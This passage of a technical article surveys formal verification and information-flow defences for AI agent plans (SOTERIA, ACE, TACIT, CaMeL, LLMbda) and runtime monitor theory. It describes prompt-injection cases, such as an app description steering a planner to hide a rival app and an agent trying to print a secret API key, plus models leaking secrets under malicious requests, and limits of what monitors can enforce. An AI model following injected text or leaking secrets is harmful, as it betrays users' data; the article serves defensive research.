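With the counter starting at zero, the flown-status check is step 1 and the cancellation is step 3, so the check comes first, as required. Both calls use `rid`, which the plan never changes. The guard allows a run to reach the cancellation only if the check returned true. These three conditions hold for every reservation in the database, so Dafny can prove the rule before the agent looks up any reservation.

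Sometimes the solver reaches no answer. SOTERIA gives Dafny 10 seconds per state, and a condition that takes longer remains unproved even if it is true. If no plan passes within eight retries, SOTERIA by default continues with the best partly verified one and relies on its run-time monitor. Operators can instead choose a stricter mode that runs only fully verified plans.

### What branches cost

A plan with one yes-or-no branch has two paths. With ten independent branches it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and with twenty it has more than a million. As the number of branches grows, checking each path separately would soon take too long.

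Many of these paths meet again, however. A longer version of the cancellation plan, in the SOTERIA appendices, has three routes to DO_CANCEL: the booking is no more than 24 hours old, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has insurance and is cancelling because of health or weather. SOTERIA joins the formulas from the three routes with "or":

Σ(DO_CANCEL) = Σ₁ ∨ Σ₂ ∨ Σ₃

The verifier can then check the precondition of the cancellation once instead of three times. If a plan has ten branches in a row, and each splits in two and rejoins before the next, it has 1,024 paths but only about thirty states, made up of ten decisions and twenty arms. An eleventh branch would double the number of paths to 2,048 but add only three states.

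Even after the paths are joined, the solver may have to split the "or" into cases again, and in the worst case there are as many cases as there were paths. Often it doesn't need to split them all. If one of the ten branches is about meals, for example, which way it goes doesn't affect whether the flown-status check came before the cancellation.

A join that keeps only the facts that hold on every arm gives the solver less work, because the formulas are smaller, but it can cause false alarms. Suppose a plan runs the flown-status check only when the customer wants to cancel, does some other work, and then cancels if the customer wants to and the check was clear. Every run is safe. But if the join loses the fact that the check ran exactly when the customer wanted to cancel, the verifier has to consider a cancellation without a check. SOTERIA's "or" preserves this link between the check and the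 customer's wish to cancel.

The Linux verifier uses *pruning* instead. It follows one path at a time, and when it reaches an instruction it has visited before, it compares the current facts with those from earlier visits. If an earlier visit passed and covered every value that is possible now, the verifier skips the rest of the path. In the airline example, a verifier that had accepted the rest of a plan for any booking up to 24 hours old wouldn't need to check it again for bookings up to 12 hours old.

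The wait is modest for plans the size of SOTERIA's. In the airline tests, the median planning time per conversation turn was between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds, depending on the model, and 99 percent of turns took less than eight seconds. These plans had around ten states, though, so the results are weak evidence of how long much larger plans would take.

### Loops

Loops are harder than branches because they have no fixed number of paths. Consider a customer who wants to cancel every reservation she can:

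```
for each r in reservations:
    clear = no_flights_flown(r.id)
    if clear: cancel_reservation(r.id)
```

This example leaves out the 24-hour rule for now. The verifier doesn't know how many reservations the customer has. It could copy the body of the loop ten times and check the result, but that wouldn't cover a customer with eleven reservations.

To cover any number of passes, the verifier needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that remains true however many times the loop has run. According to a reader's comment on *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel* (2019), the verifier must prove that the invariant holds when the loop begins, that each pass preserves it, and that it is strong enough at the end to show that the rest of the program is safe. For the customer's reservations, a suitable invariant is "every cancellation so far followed a flown-status check on the same reservation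 that returned true". It holds before the first pass because there are no cancellations yet. Each pass preserves it by adding either no cancellation or one that follows its own check, so it still holds when the loop ends, and at that point it is the same as the airline's rule.

Finding the invariant is the hard part, and the comment's author suggested that programmers supply it so that the kernel only has to verify it. A language model could likewise supply an invariant with the plan it writes. The proof would fail if the invariant were wrong, so nobody would have to trust the model's invariant.

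An invariant still doesn't show that the loop stops. This loop does stop, because it goes through a finite list once, but a loop that keeps checking a flight's status until it changes might never stop.

The kernel's developers first avoided the problem by banning loops. They allowed bounded loops in 2019, but the verifier checks those by simulating the passes, which can be slow. *A different approach to BPF loops* (Corbet, 2021) describes a helper function, `bpf_loop()`, that repeats code a stated number of times. Because the kernel controls the repetition, the verifier can assume that the loop ends. One program that had taken nearly 30 seconds to verify took 0.15 seconds with the helper.

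Ordinary loops remain a problem. Zingerman's *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (2026) proposed *widening* the loop's counter, so that the verifier considers all the counter's values together. For a counter that runs from 0 to 999, the verifier might need two visits to the loop instead of a thousand. In a trial on about 6,700 programs, 382 needed a lot of checking, and the new method cut the work by more than half for 89 of those. But the verifier also rejected 38 programs that it had previously accepted. Widening can make things worse when another variable changes unpredictably, because the verifier then has to consider leaving the loop on every pass, each time with a different value of that variable.

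SOTERIA rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier state, because it handles the states in order and needs every path to be finite. The formal grammar includes a `for_each` action, which applies an operation to the items in a list, but He and colleagues don't explain how the verifier would treat it. If the customer names two reservations, the planner can write out the steps for both. If she says "all of them" and the number is unknown, SOTERIA has to find out how many there are before making another plan.

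A verifier can't prove that a language model will eventually decide to stop, so the program must limit any loop that depends on that decision. Some agent software has no effective limit. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a static analyser on 6,549 repositories of agent software, looking for loops that could call models or tools repeatedly without an effective bound. The analyser flagged 74 cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. One loop ended only when the model stopped requesting web searches. The study doesn't report how many such loops the analyser missed, so it doesn't establish how common they are.

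### Verifying procedures once and reusing them

Many requests to an airline involve the same few procedures. SOTERIA therefore has a library of *sub-plans*, each of which covers one procedure, such as a cancellation or a refund. Language models help to write them during a one-time set-up, and the verifier checks each one separately. When a customer asks to cancel and get her money back, the planner writes a short parent plan that invokes two sub-plans:

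```
START:      invoke cancel(rid, reason, now)
              if accepted: goto REFUND
              if halted:   goto ESCALATE

REFUND:     invoke refund(rid)
              if accepted: goto DONE
              if halted:   goto ESCALATE
```

A sub-plan has a contract, as a tool does. The cancellation sub-plan requires a valid reservation number and guarantees that the reservation will either be cancelled or, if the rules don't permit it, stay unchanged. When the verifier checks the parent plan, it proves that the precondition holds where the sub-plan is used and assumes the postcondition from then on, without checking the sub-plan's steps again. If a task combines three procedures with eight paths each, a single plan has 512 paths, but a parent plan that uses them as sub-plans has at most eight, because each sub-plan has only two outcomes.

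He and colleagues measured the effect on the airline tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the planner and eight retries:

| | With sub-plans | Without sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of states in a plan | 8 | 11 |
| Plans that passed on the first attempt | 48.5% | 23.3% |
| Plans that passed within the retry limit | 65 of 68 | 38 of 60 |

The researchers say that sub-plans nearly doubled the number of verified plans. The totals differ, so it is fairer to compare the rates, which were 96 percent with sub-plans and 63 percent without. That is still a large improvement, although it comes from one small model in one domain. Without sub-plans, the planner kept breaking the policy from one attempt to the next because a correction required it to redesign the plan, whereas the failures that remained with sub-plans were mostly syntax errors, which are easier to fix.

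Checking sub-plans separately can miss violations of a rule that connects calls in different plans. One airline rule requires an agent that has looked up a reservation to check the reservation's flown status before transferring the customer to a human. A sub-plan for changing flights might look up the reservation, find a basic economy ticket and halt, after which the parent plan transfers the customer without that check. Together the two plans break the rule, but the sub-plan obeys it on its own because it transfers nobody, and the parent appears to obey it because its log contains no lookup. Contracts in SOTERIA describe inputs and outputs, so the parent's proof has no record of the lookup unless somebody adds that fact to what the sub-plan returns. SOTERIA's run-time monitor could still block the transfer, because its trace includes the calls from both plans.

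## How can a checker prove where a plan's data may go?

SOTERIA's provenance map records which tools supplied a value. That is enough for a rule about refund amounts, but a privacy rule depends on where the value could go. To protect a bank customer's account number, for example, a checker has to find every place the number could end up, even if a plan copies it into a variable, pastes it into a longer message and sends the message three steps later. It can do this by giving each piece of data a label, as CaMeL does, and following the labels through the plan.

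### Labels and the order between them

ACE, the plan-first system that Li and colleagues designed, uses sets of categories as labels, in a scheme that goes back to Dorothy Denning's work in 1976. If the categories are financial, medical and personal, there are eight possible labels, from the empty set ∅ for public data to the set of all three. Data with label A may flow to a place with label B if B contains every category in A:

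A ⊑ B  means  A ⊆ B

The sign ⊑ means "may flow to". For example, {personal} ⊑ {personal, financial}, but neither {personal} nor {financial} may flow to the other. An app also has a label, called its *clearance*, which lists the kinds of data it may receive.

When a plan combines two pieces of data, the result's label is the *join* of their labels, written A ⊔ B. The join is the smallest label that both may flow to. For sets of categories, it is their union, so a message that contains a customer's name and her bank balance has the label {personal} ⊔ {financial} = {personal, financial}. Mathematicians call an ordering like this a *lattice*.

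Labels can also record trust. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret, and a label can hold neither mark, either one, or both. Data may flow only to places whose labels include all its marks. Text from a stranger's email carries a U, so it cannot set a payment's recipient if that argument accepts only trusted data. The user's words carry no mark and may go anywhere.

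### Following the bank details

Li and colleagues illustrate their analysis with a two-line plan:

```
def main():
    data: str = load_bank_details()
    send_email(content=data)
```

The app that loads the bank details has clearance {financial}, and the email app has clearance {personal}. Suppose the user's request contains nothing sensitive, so its label is ∅.

ACE treats a step inside the plan differently from a call to an app. If the plan itself joins two strings or adds two numbers, the result takes the join of the inputs' labels and nothing can leak, because the data has not left the plan. A call to an app f with inputs x₁ to xₙ and output y has to pass a check. Writing L for "the label of":

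L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ) ⊑ L(f), and afterwards L(y) = L(f)

ACE can't inspect what the app does internally, so it treats the output as data that may contain anything the app has permission to handle, and labels it with the app's whole clearance. This is why the output of `load_bank_details` gets a financial label even though the app has no inputs.

| Step | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | `data` has label ∅ |
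| `load_bank_details()` | ∅ ⊑ {financial} holds | `data` has label {financial} |
| `send_email(content=data)` | {financial} ⊑ {personal} fails | ACE rejects the plan |

The analyser rejects the plan before any app has run and without using an actual account number. If the plan took only the last four digits and put them into a friendly sentence, it would still fail the check. Both steps happen inside the plan, so the sentence would still carry the financial label.

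The method is coarse. Clearance applies to a whole app, so if the user gave the email app financial clearance, ACE would let the plan send her bank details to her accountant or to a stranger. If the email app had only personal clearance, ACE would refuse to email even branch opening hours returned by the bank's app, because they would also carry a financial label. The user's request has a single label too, which ACE adds to every flow because the request shaped the whole plan. If she typed her account number into the request and labeled it financial, the agent couldn't send any email through that app. The method also depends on correct labels, which the user supplies in ACE.

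Loops cause less trouble here than they did for SOTERIA. Take another of the researchers' examples, slightly shortened:

```
a = ""
for i in range(4):
    network_send(a)
    a = load_bank_details()
```

The loop's first pass sends a harmless empty string, and the second sends the bank details. ACE analyses the loop body, finds that `a` now has a financial label, and analyses the body again with that label. It repeats this until the labels stop changing and then checks every call against the final labels, and in this case the check on `network_send` fails.

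In effect, the final labels are a loop invariant, which holds however many times the loop runs. The analyser can find it without help because there are only finitely many labels to try. ACE also adds the label of a guard's data to whatever the branch changes, since a branch can reveal a secret without copying it. Finding the invariant is easy because labels carry little information. They can't express the airline's flown-status rule, which depends on the order of two calls and the result of one.

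### Planning without seeing the apps

ACE analyses a plan written by a planner that doesn't know which apps the user has installed. This design responds to an attack on an earlier system, IsolateGPT, which runs each app in isolation but lets its planner read the apps' descriptions. Li and colleagues gave IsolateGPT two taxi apps and asked it to compare fares. One app's description contained an instruction to leave out the competing app, and the planner followed it.

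ACE therefore works in three stages:

1. **An abstract plan.** A language model reads only the user's request. It makes up the apps it would like to have, with a name, a description and the types of the inputs and output for each, and then writes a program that uses them. For a request to summarise a document, it might invent `DocumentLoader` and `TextSummarizer`.
2. **A concrete plan.** ACE matches each invented app with an installed one. A text-similarity filter removes irrelevant apps, and a language model compares the remaining candidates one pair at a time, writing small functions to convert the inputs and outputs. ACE then runs the label analysis on the possible assignments and rejects those that fail. If none passes, it stops with an error.
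3. **Isolated execution.** Each app runs in its own container, with only the privileges it needs. All data passes through a central process that checks its type and hands it on.

Comparing one pair at a time prevents the taxi attack, because one app's description can't affect whether its rival gets a match. A misleading description might still get its own app an undeserved match. The label analysis would then limit which data that app could receive, but it wouldn't stop the app from giving false answers. When several assignments are possible, ACE prefers one set of apps to another if it needs strictly fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network.

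The proof depends on isolating the apps from one another, because the analyser checks only the flows that appear in the plan. If two apps could exchange data outside the plan, bank details could pass from one to the other without being checked.

The abstract plan is a program in a restricted version of Python. A for-loop can only count through a range of integers, whose length may vary. The condition of a while-loop must be a single variable, and neither kind of loop may contain a `break`. The planner must declare the type of every variable and may not put a function call inside a larger expression. With these limits, each statement becomes a flow from named inputs to a named output, which is enough for the analysis. The analysis assumes that every loop ends but does not prove it.

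### What ACE's tests found, and what the design costs

Li and colleagues tested ACE in 2025 on InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections hidden in tool results. It has 1,054 cases, built from 17 ordinary apps and 52 attacker apps. In each case, an ordinary app returns text telling the agent to use an attacker app, either to harm the user directly or to steal data. No attacker app ran in any of the cases, whichever language models ACE used.

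That result was expected if the software worked at all, because the plan is complete before the malicious text arrives and none of ACE's models ever reads the text. The score is good evidence for planning first and isolating the apps, but it provides little evidence about the label analysis, which the researchers demonstrate on small example plans like the two above.

Completing the user's tasks was harder. The best pair of models, GPT-4o for the abstract plan and o3-mini for the matching, succeeded in 75.2 percent of cases. ACE found the right installed app in 82.1 percent of cases, and when it did, the app ran without an error 91.7 percent of the time. With one model in both roles, the success rate was 67.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, 66.7 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 47.2 percent for GPT-4o.

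Faulty conversion functions caused some of the errors, and newer models would probably write better ones. They might help less with another failure that Li and colleagues describe, in which a user asked, "Find my future flight." She had an app that searched her existing reservations, but the planner had no information about it. The planner instead invented a tool for finding new flights by origin, destination and date, and the matcher classified the tool and her app as doing different things. A planner with a list of the installed apps would have been much more likely to interpret her request correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that more detailed requests can recover some of the lost utility.

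The larger drawback is that an app's output never reaches ACE's language models. The plan can compare an output with a number, combine it with other data or pass it to another app, but the planner can't read it and revise the plan. An airline's plan could branch on whether a booking is more than 24 hours old, but not on whether a customer's letter describes a health problem that her insurance covers, unless somebody had installed an app that reads such letters and returns yes or no.

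### Putting the rule into the types

TACIT lets its agent read ordinary results and hides only secret ones. The Scala compiler does the label analysis by checking the types in each code snippet the agent submits.

In TACIT a *capability* is a value in the program that gives code the power to do something, such as write to a particular file. Scala normally records in a function's type what goes in and what comes out. With an experimental extension called *capture checking*, the type also records which capabilities the function may use:

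```
String -> Int          uses no capabilities
String ->{f} Unit      may use f, for example to write to a file
```

(`Unit` means the function returns nothing of interest.) A function with no capabilities is *pure*, which means it can compute a result from its input but can't print, write to a file or send anything over the network.

Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can work on the contents only by passing a function to one of the wrapper's methods, such as `map`, which applies the function and wraps the result again. The method accepts only pure functions. The compiler therefore accepts this snippet, which computes the length of a secret key:

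```
requestFileSystem("secrets") {
  val key = readClassified("/secrets/api-keys/github.txt")
  key.map { k => k.length }
}
```

The length comes back inside a `Classified` wrapper. In one of the experiments, an agent tried to print the key instead, with code much like this:

```
requestFileSystem("secrets") {
  val key = readClassified("/secrets/api-keys/github.txt")
  key.map { k => println(s"GitHub API Key: $k") }
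}
```

The compiler rejected the code because `map` required a function of type `String -> Unit` and was given one of type `String ->{x$1} Unit`. Here `x$1` is the name in the error message for the capability that printing needs. The code never ran, and the agent got the error message so that it could try something else.

TACIT's wrapper amounts to a lattice of two labels, public and classified, and `map` never moves data from classified to public. The agent can still use data it can't see by passing it to a second, trusted language model, which runs locally and returns its answer in the same wrapper. For example, the agent can have this model summarise a secret contract and then print the summary. The user sees the summary on screen, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. The wrapper stays in place in later turns, so the agent can't unwrap the summary later.

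File access works in a similar way. The `requestFileSystem` call above grants a capability only for the code between its braces, and the compiler rejects code that would let a file handle escape them. TACIT does some checks only at run time, such as whether a path lies inside the permitted folder, because the path may not be known earlier.

These types restrict what code can do with its data and capabilities, but they don't check that it follows a procedure. In the airline benchmark, the cancellation function takes a reservation number and returns a reservation, so a snippet that cancels RES123 without checking whether its flights have been flown still compiles.

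### TACIT's experiments

For the main safety test, Odersky and colleagues put API keys, a database and secret documents in a folder of a software project. They paired 12 legitimate tasks with 10 injected attacks each, and added 11 malicious requests in which the user asked for the secrets, sometimes while posing as an administrator. Each model did all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` wrappers and once with them in plain text.

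| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks without wrappers, 120 trials with injected text | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks without wrappers, 11 malicious requests | 2 | 8 |
| Leaks with wrappers, all 131 trials | 0 | 0 |
| Legitimate tasks completed without wrappers | 83.3% | 88.3% |
| Legitimate tasks completed with wrappers | 99.2% | 90.0% |

The researchers designed this test around the one property that the wrapper guarantees, so the absence of leaks with wrappers mostly confirms that the implementation matches the design. The results without wrappers are more informative. Sonnet resisted every injection, but MiniMax leaked secrets in most of the malicious requests. A company that relied on training alone would have to assess how well its model had been trained, and do so again whenever it changed models. The researchers think Sonnet's higher completion rate with wrappers may be partly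 an artefact, because without them it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Writing Scala instead of ordinary tool calls could have made the agents worse at their jobs. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, it made them slightly better:

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
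| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

The researchers credit the structured results and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 43.3 percent with tool calls and 41.7 percent with Scala, a difference of five problems. Neither result suggests that the types reduce performance much.

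Agents rarely had trouble with the compiler. On τ²-bench, between 0.3 and 7.9 percent of snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and domain, and those took between 1.1 and 1.4 retries on average. Some mistakes were unrelated to security. For example, a dollar sign has a special meaning in Scala text and must be doubled, but agents often didn't double it when writing a price.

Odersky and colleagues list several limits of TACIT. It doesn't make an agent's answers correct. Secret data could affect how long a computation takes, so someone who timed it could learn a little about the secret. If the agent starts an external program, Scala's checks don't apply inside that program, so the guarantee depends on the list of permitted commands. Library authors can exempt a module from the checks, but they then have to verify it by other means. The basic type system has machine-checked proofs,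 but the restricted version of Scala that agents must use still lacks a full proof. People who know Scala also have to write about 1,000 lines of reusable code, plus a few hundred more for a domain such as the airline's.

### Tracking labels during the run

CaMeL commits to a complete program, as ACE does, but works out the labels while the program runs. The program is in a subset of Python, and a special interpreter executes it and labels every value with the *sources* it came from and the *readers* who may see it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give this example, here slightly simplified:

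```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant("Extract Bob's email from: " + messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The second line sends the messages to the quarantined model. Somebody who posts in the channel can't add a tool call to this program, but might get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. Suppose the policy allows a direct message only if the recipient's address came from a trusted source. CaMeL runs the first two lines, then blocks the direct message at the third because `email` came from the channel.

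CaMeLoT adds a static check in front of CaMeL, and it can reject this program before the first line runs. It puts the sources in order of decreasing trust:

trusted < user < untrusted < quarantined model

A value computed from several others takes the least trusted of their labels. The address comes from the quarantined model, so it gets the least trusted label and fails the policy. The checker returns the offending path to the planner, which can write a new program before any tool call has run.

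Static checking and run-time tracking can often reach the same verdict on data that a program copies from one variable to another, and static checking reaches it sooner. Run-time tracking does better when the label depends on the data. For example, a calendar entry's description is trustworthy if the user wrote it and untrustworthy if a guest did, and only people on the guest list may read it. Neither the author nor the guest list is known until the agent fetches the entry. CaMeLoT therefore has to treat every such description as untrusted, and it leaves rules about readers to CaMeL. CaMeL can let a plan send the entry to an invited guest but stop it from sending the entry to a stranger, a distinction that ACE's clearances can't make.

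Nikolaou and colleagues measured how much of CaMeL's checking they could do before a program runs. They reproduced 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. The other six depended on facts available only during the run. They then tested their checker and CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the program failed to do what the user wanted under either system. The two checks agreed on 59 of the remaining 75, accepting 42 and blocking 17. Most of the 16 disagreements occurred because CaMeL blocked a program over details such as who could read a file.

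### Is Python the wrong language for plans?

CaMeL runs a subset of Python, and Tallam and Miller argue that it therefore inherits features that make static analysis difficult. A Python variable can hold a number and later a list. An error can make the program jump elsewhere, and *reflection* lets a program inspect and change its own parts as it runs. They propose replacing the Python subset with a small typed language that has bounded loops, explicit conditions and labels built into its types. Tallam and Miller work for a security company, and their proposal comes without an implementation.

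The criticism applies more to Python as a whole than to the subset. CaMeLoT does analyse CaMeL's programs statically, which is easier because CaMeL already excludes arbitrary while-loops. When a program used something the analyser couldn't handle, such as changing a list in place, the researchers asked the model to rewrite it. ACE's plans are also written in a kind of Python, with declared types. But each restriction removes something a planner might want to write. CaMeL, for example, doesn't let a program define its own functions. Odersky and colleagues separately argue that if it did, a precise analysis of the whole program could take exponential time in the worst case. TACIT allows such functions because each one's type specifies what it may use, so the compiler can check them separately.

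### How CaMeL compares on AgentDojo

Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67 percent and blame many of the failures on a policy that treats all untrusted data as equally risky. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on the same benchmark and set their results beside the ones CaMeL's own developers had published. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini, CaMeL | o4-mini, TACIT |
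|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

The researchers describe the two systems' scores as comparable, which is fair for banking tasks. But with o4-mini, TACIT was more than 20 points behind on workspace and Slack tasks, and with Gemini, CaMeL failed almost every travel task. Each system allowed one successful attack in 1,926 trials. TACIT's failure is debatable. The agent booked the hotel the user had asked for, but it quoted reviews in which the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel, and the benchmark counted the mention of that hotel as a successful attack.

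CaMeL's scores also depend on how strictly it runs. Garby and colleagues report that turning on its policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. They also point out that nobody has proved CaMeL's tracking sound, and that it can miss a label when a program skips a branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, acknowledges that labels can be missed this way.

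Run-time tracking can come with a proof, though. LLMbda, a small language by Garby and colleagues, attaches a label to every value and updates it at every step. They proved that it has a form of *noninterference*, meaning that if two runs start from inputs that differ only in their secrets, an observer of the public results can't tell them apart. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of the results. It doesn't cover what the observer could learn from whether a run finishes. A computer checked the proof, which covers agents that write and run their own code. On the banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and it resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks.

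## What can each method prove that the other cannot?

The airline's flown-status rule applies to each run separately, while noninterference compares two runs. No gate can enforce a rule that compares runs, except by enforcing a stricter rule instead. Other rules are easy for a gate to enforce but hard for a whole-program analysis to prove. Four computer security papers, written between 2000 and 2012, explain most of these differences. They are about programs in general, but an agent's tool calls fit their idea of steps that a monitor can observe.

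### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers any mechanism that follows a program's steps and stops the program just before a step that would break the policy. A per-call gate is one such mechanism. It has the past calls and the proposed one, but no information about later calls or other runs the agent might have had. Schneider derived three conditions a policy must meet for such a mechanism to enforce it. In these conditions, T is the set of all traces the agent could produce, and p(σ) is the gate's test of a single trace σ.

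1. The policy holds for T exactly when p(σ) is true for every σ in T. The gate has only the current trace, so its verdict can't depend on the others.
2. If a finite trace τ fails p, so does every longer trace that begins with τ. The agent might stop right after τ, so the gate can't let a bad trace through in the hope that a later call will mend it.
3. If a trace fails p, it already fails after finitely many calls. Otherwise the gate would never have a moment at which to block anything.

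A rule that meets these conditions is a *safety property*, which means that some bad thing never happens. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) describe the bad thing as something an observer can detect in finite time and no later event can put right. They contrast this with a *liveness property*, which requires a good thing to happen eventually and which a run can still satisfy whatever has happened so far. Every rule about single traces can be expressed as a safety property combined with a liveness property.

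Schneider's result shows that no monitor can enforce a rule that is not a safety property, but some safety properties are unenforceable too. To enforce a rule, the monitor needs enough memory to store whatever information the rule depends on. It must also be able to observe every step and stop the program, and the program must not be able to tamper with it.

Schneider's monitor ends the run at the first violation, while an agent's gate usually returns an error and lets the model try something else. Schneider concluded that allowing another attempt does not let a monitor enforce any more policies. Agent-C's solver is also limited to safety properties. It checks whether the trace can still end in a way that satisfies the rule, and once it can't, no later call can change that. The check is therefore a safety property, even when the rule itself is not.

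### Events that a gate can observe but not prevent

Suppose nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This rule is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone. But as Schneider pointed out, a monitor cannot enforce it, because stopping the program does not stop the clock. If the limit counted the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program, but the person waiting would be no better off.

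*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into *controllable* ones, which a monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, such as a tick of the clock, which it can't. In one of the paper's examples, a rule forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by noticing the failure, counting the ticks and refusing any login that comes too soon. Another example requires a delivery within three time units of a request. No monitor can enforce this rule, because the event that breaks it is a tick.

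Their theorem gives conditions that are sufficient as well as necessary. Let U be the set of traces that could occur in the system, and O the set of only observable events. A monitor can enforce a policy exactly when all of these hold:

- Every trace in U that breaks the policy has a finite beginning that no continuation could make lawful, and that beginning does not end with an event from O.
- An algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a lawful one.
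- The empty trace is lawful, so the system starts in compliance.

The theorem also assumes that an algorithm can decide which finite traces belong to U. For an airline agent, a plane's departure is only observable, while a cancellation is controllable. A gate that checks each tool call and receives departure notices can therefore enforce "never cancel a flight that has left". It cannot enforce "refund the customer within three minutes of cancelling", because the model may be too slow. A whole-program analysis could prove that the refund meets the deadline only if the tool contracts limited how long each step takes, and the proof would be only as reliable as those limits.

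### What the text of the program adds

Schneider left open how much more a checker could do if it had information about a program's future or alternative runs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compared monitoring with static analysis, which must accept or reject a program in finite time before it runs. For programs in a general-purpose language, static analysis can enforce exactly the *decidable* policies, those for which some algorithm always gives the right answer. By Rice's theorem, the flown-status rule is undecidable, so static analysis cannot enforce it for these programs.

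Monitors have a looser upper limit. A monitor can enforce a policy only if a search through all the finite beginnings of a program's possible runs would eventually find a violation if one exists, though the search may go on forever if none does. All decidable policies meet this condition, and so do some undecidable ones, such as a ban on writing to the part of a disk that a computer boots from. A monitor doesn't have to predict whether the program will ever write there, because it can wait until the program tries.

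Monitoring is therefore the more powerful method, since a monitor with a copy of the program can run the whole static analysis as soon as the program loads. But Hamlen and colleagues warn that this comparison assumes both methods have the same information, and with agents they often don't. A gate on an ordinary agent loop has no program to analyse, because the model hasn't yet generated its later calls. The ranking also assumes a general-purpose language, whereas designers restrict plan languages so that an analyser can settle more questions.

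The same paper covers *program rewriting*, in which a tool changes the program before it runs. The new program must obey the policy, and if the old one already obeyed it, the new one must behave equivalently. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy that an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if a secret file weren't in a directory. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to determine what the program would have done with a different listing. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that every listing it requests omits the file, without having to determine whether the original program would have violated the policy. An agent's builder could do much the same by giving the plan a lookup tool that leaves secret fields out of the record.

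### Check the flown status before cancelling

The flown-status rule is a safety property, and the event that breaks it is a cancellation, which the gate can prevent. Schneider represents such rules as small machines that change state as the program runs. His simplest example forbids sending messages after reading a file, and needs only two states. The airline's version has to remember which reservations have passed the check:

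```
clear = {}

when no_flights_flown(r) returns true:
    add r to clear
when the agent proposes cancel_reservation(r):
    allow it only if r is in clear
```

A whole-program analysis can prove the same rule about a plan program, as SOTERIA does with its call logs. The proof covers every possible run of that one program, but does not cover calls outside the plan. The gate's guarantee covers any sequence of calls the model makes, but only as far as the run has gone.

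### Read the file back after writing it

NeMo Guardrails, one of the systems that He and colleagues compared with SOTERIA, uses a language model to judge each proposed action. It could block a write that lacked an earlier read, but it could not make the agent read the file afterwards.

A better judge would not have solved this problem. Like the earlier rule about closing an opened file, this rule fails Schneider's second condition because a later call can repair the violation.

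A gate that controls the end of the task can enforce a different rule, that the agent may not report the task as finished while a written file remains unread. This is a safety property, and the gate can block the report that would violate it. The rule still doesn't guarantee a read, because the agent could crash, run out of budget or keep doing other things. Schneider describes the same gap in a rule for online sellers. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing.

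The gate could also read the file itself. Basin and colleagues mention more powerful monitors that can insert actions as well as stop them, and can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Such a monitor could add a read to the trace, but somebody would still have to compare the result with what the agent meant to write.

A whole-program analysis can prove that every successful path through a plan contains the read. It must also prove that the plan ends, because a run could otherwise loop forever between the write and the read. SOTERIA's plans have no loops, so this is easy. For a plan with loops, the usual way to prove it is to find a quantity that shrinks on every pass and can't shrink forever, such as the number of files left to process. The proof assumes that each tool returns and that the agent follows the plan to the end, so it establishes only that the plan calls for the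 read. A power cut between the write and the read would leave the file unread under either method.

### Refund no more than 500 dollars in total

A limit on total refunds is another safety property, and a gate can enforce it by storing one number, the amount refunded so far. Before each refund, the gate adds the proposed amount to that number and blocks the call if the sum exceeds $500. The gate doesn't need to estimate the refund because the call contains the actual amount.

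The gate must receive every refund to enforce a limit on the total. If two agents serve the same customer through separate gates with separate totals, each can refund $500. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish mechanisms that lack computing power from those that cannot observe the relevant events. These gates are the second kind, so they need a shared total rather than more computing power.

An analyser has no amounts before the run. Sometimes it can prove a limit anyway. If a plan contains at most two refunds and the tool's contract caps each at $200, no run can refund more than $400. If the contract only says that prices are positive, the analyser has to reject the plan, unless the plan contains its own test:

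```
total = 0
for each r in reservations:
    amount = get_reservation(r.id).price
    if total + amount <= 500:
        cancel_reservation(r.id)
        refund(r.id, amount)
        total = total + amount
```

This example leaves out the other cancellation rules. The loop invariant is that `total` equals the sum refunded so far and is at most 500. It holds before the first pass, and the guard preserves it on every pass whatever the prices are, so the analyser can prove the limit without knowing them.

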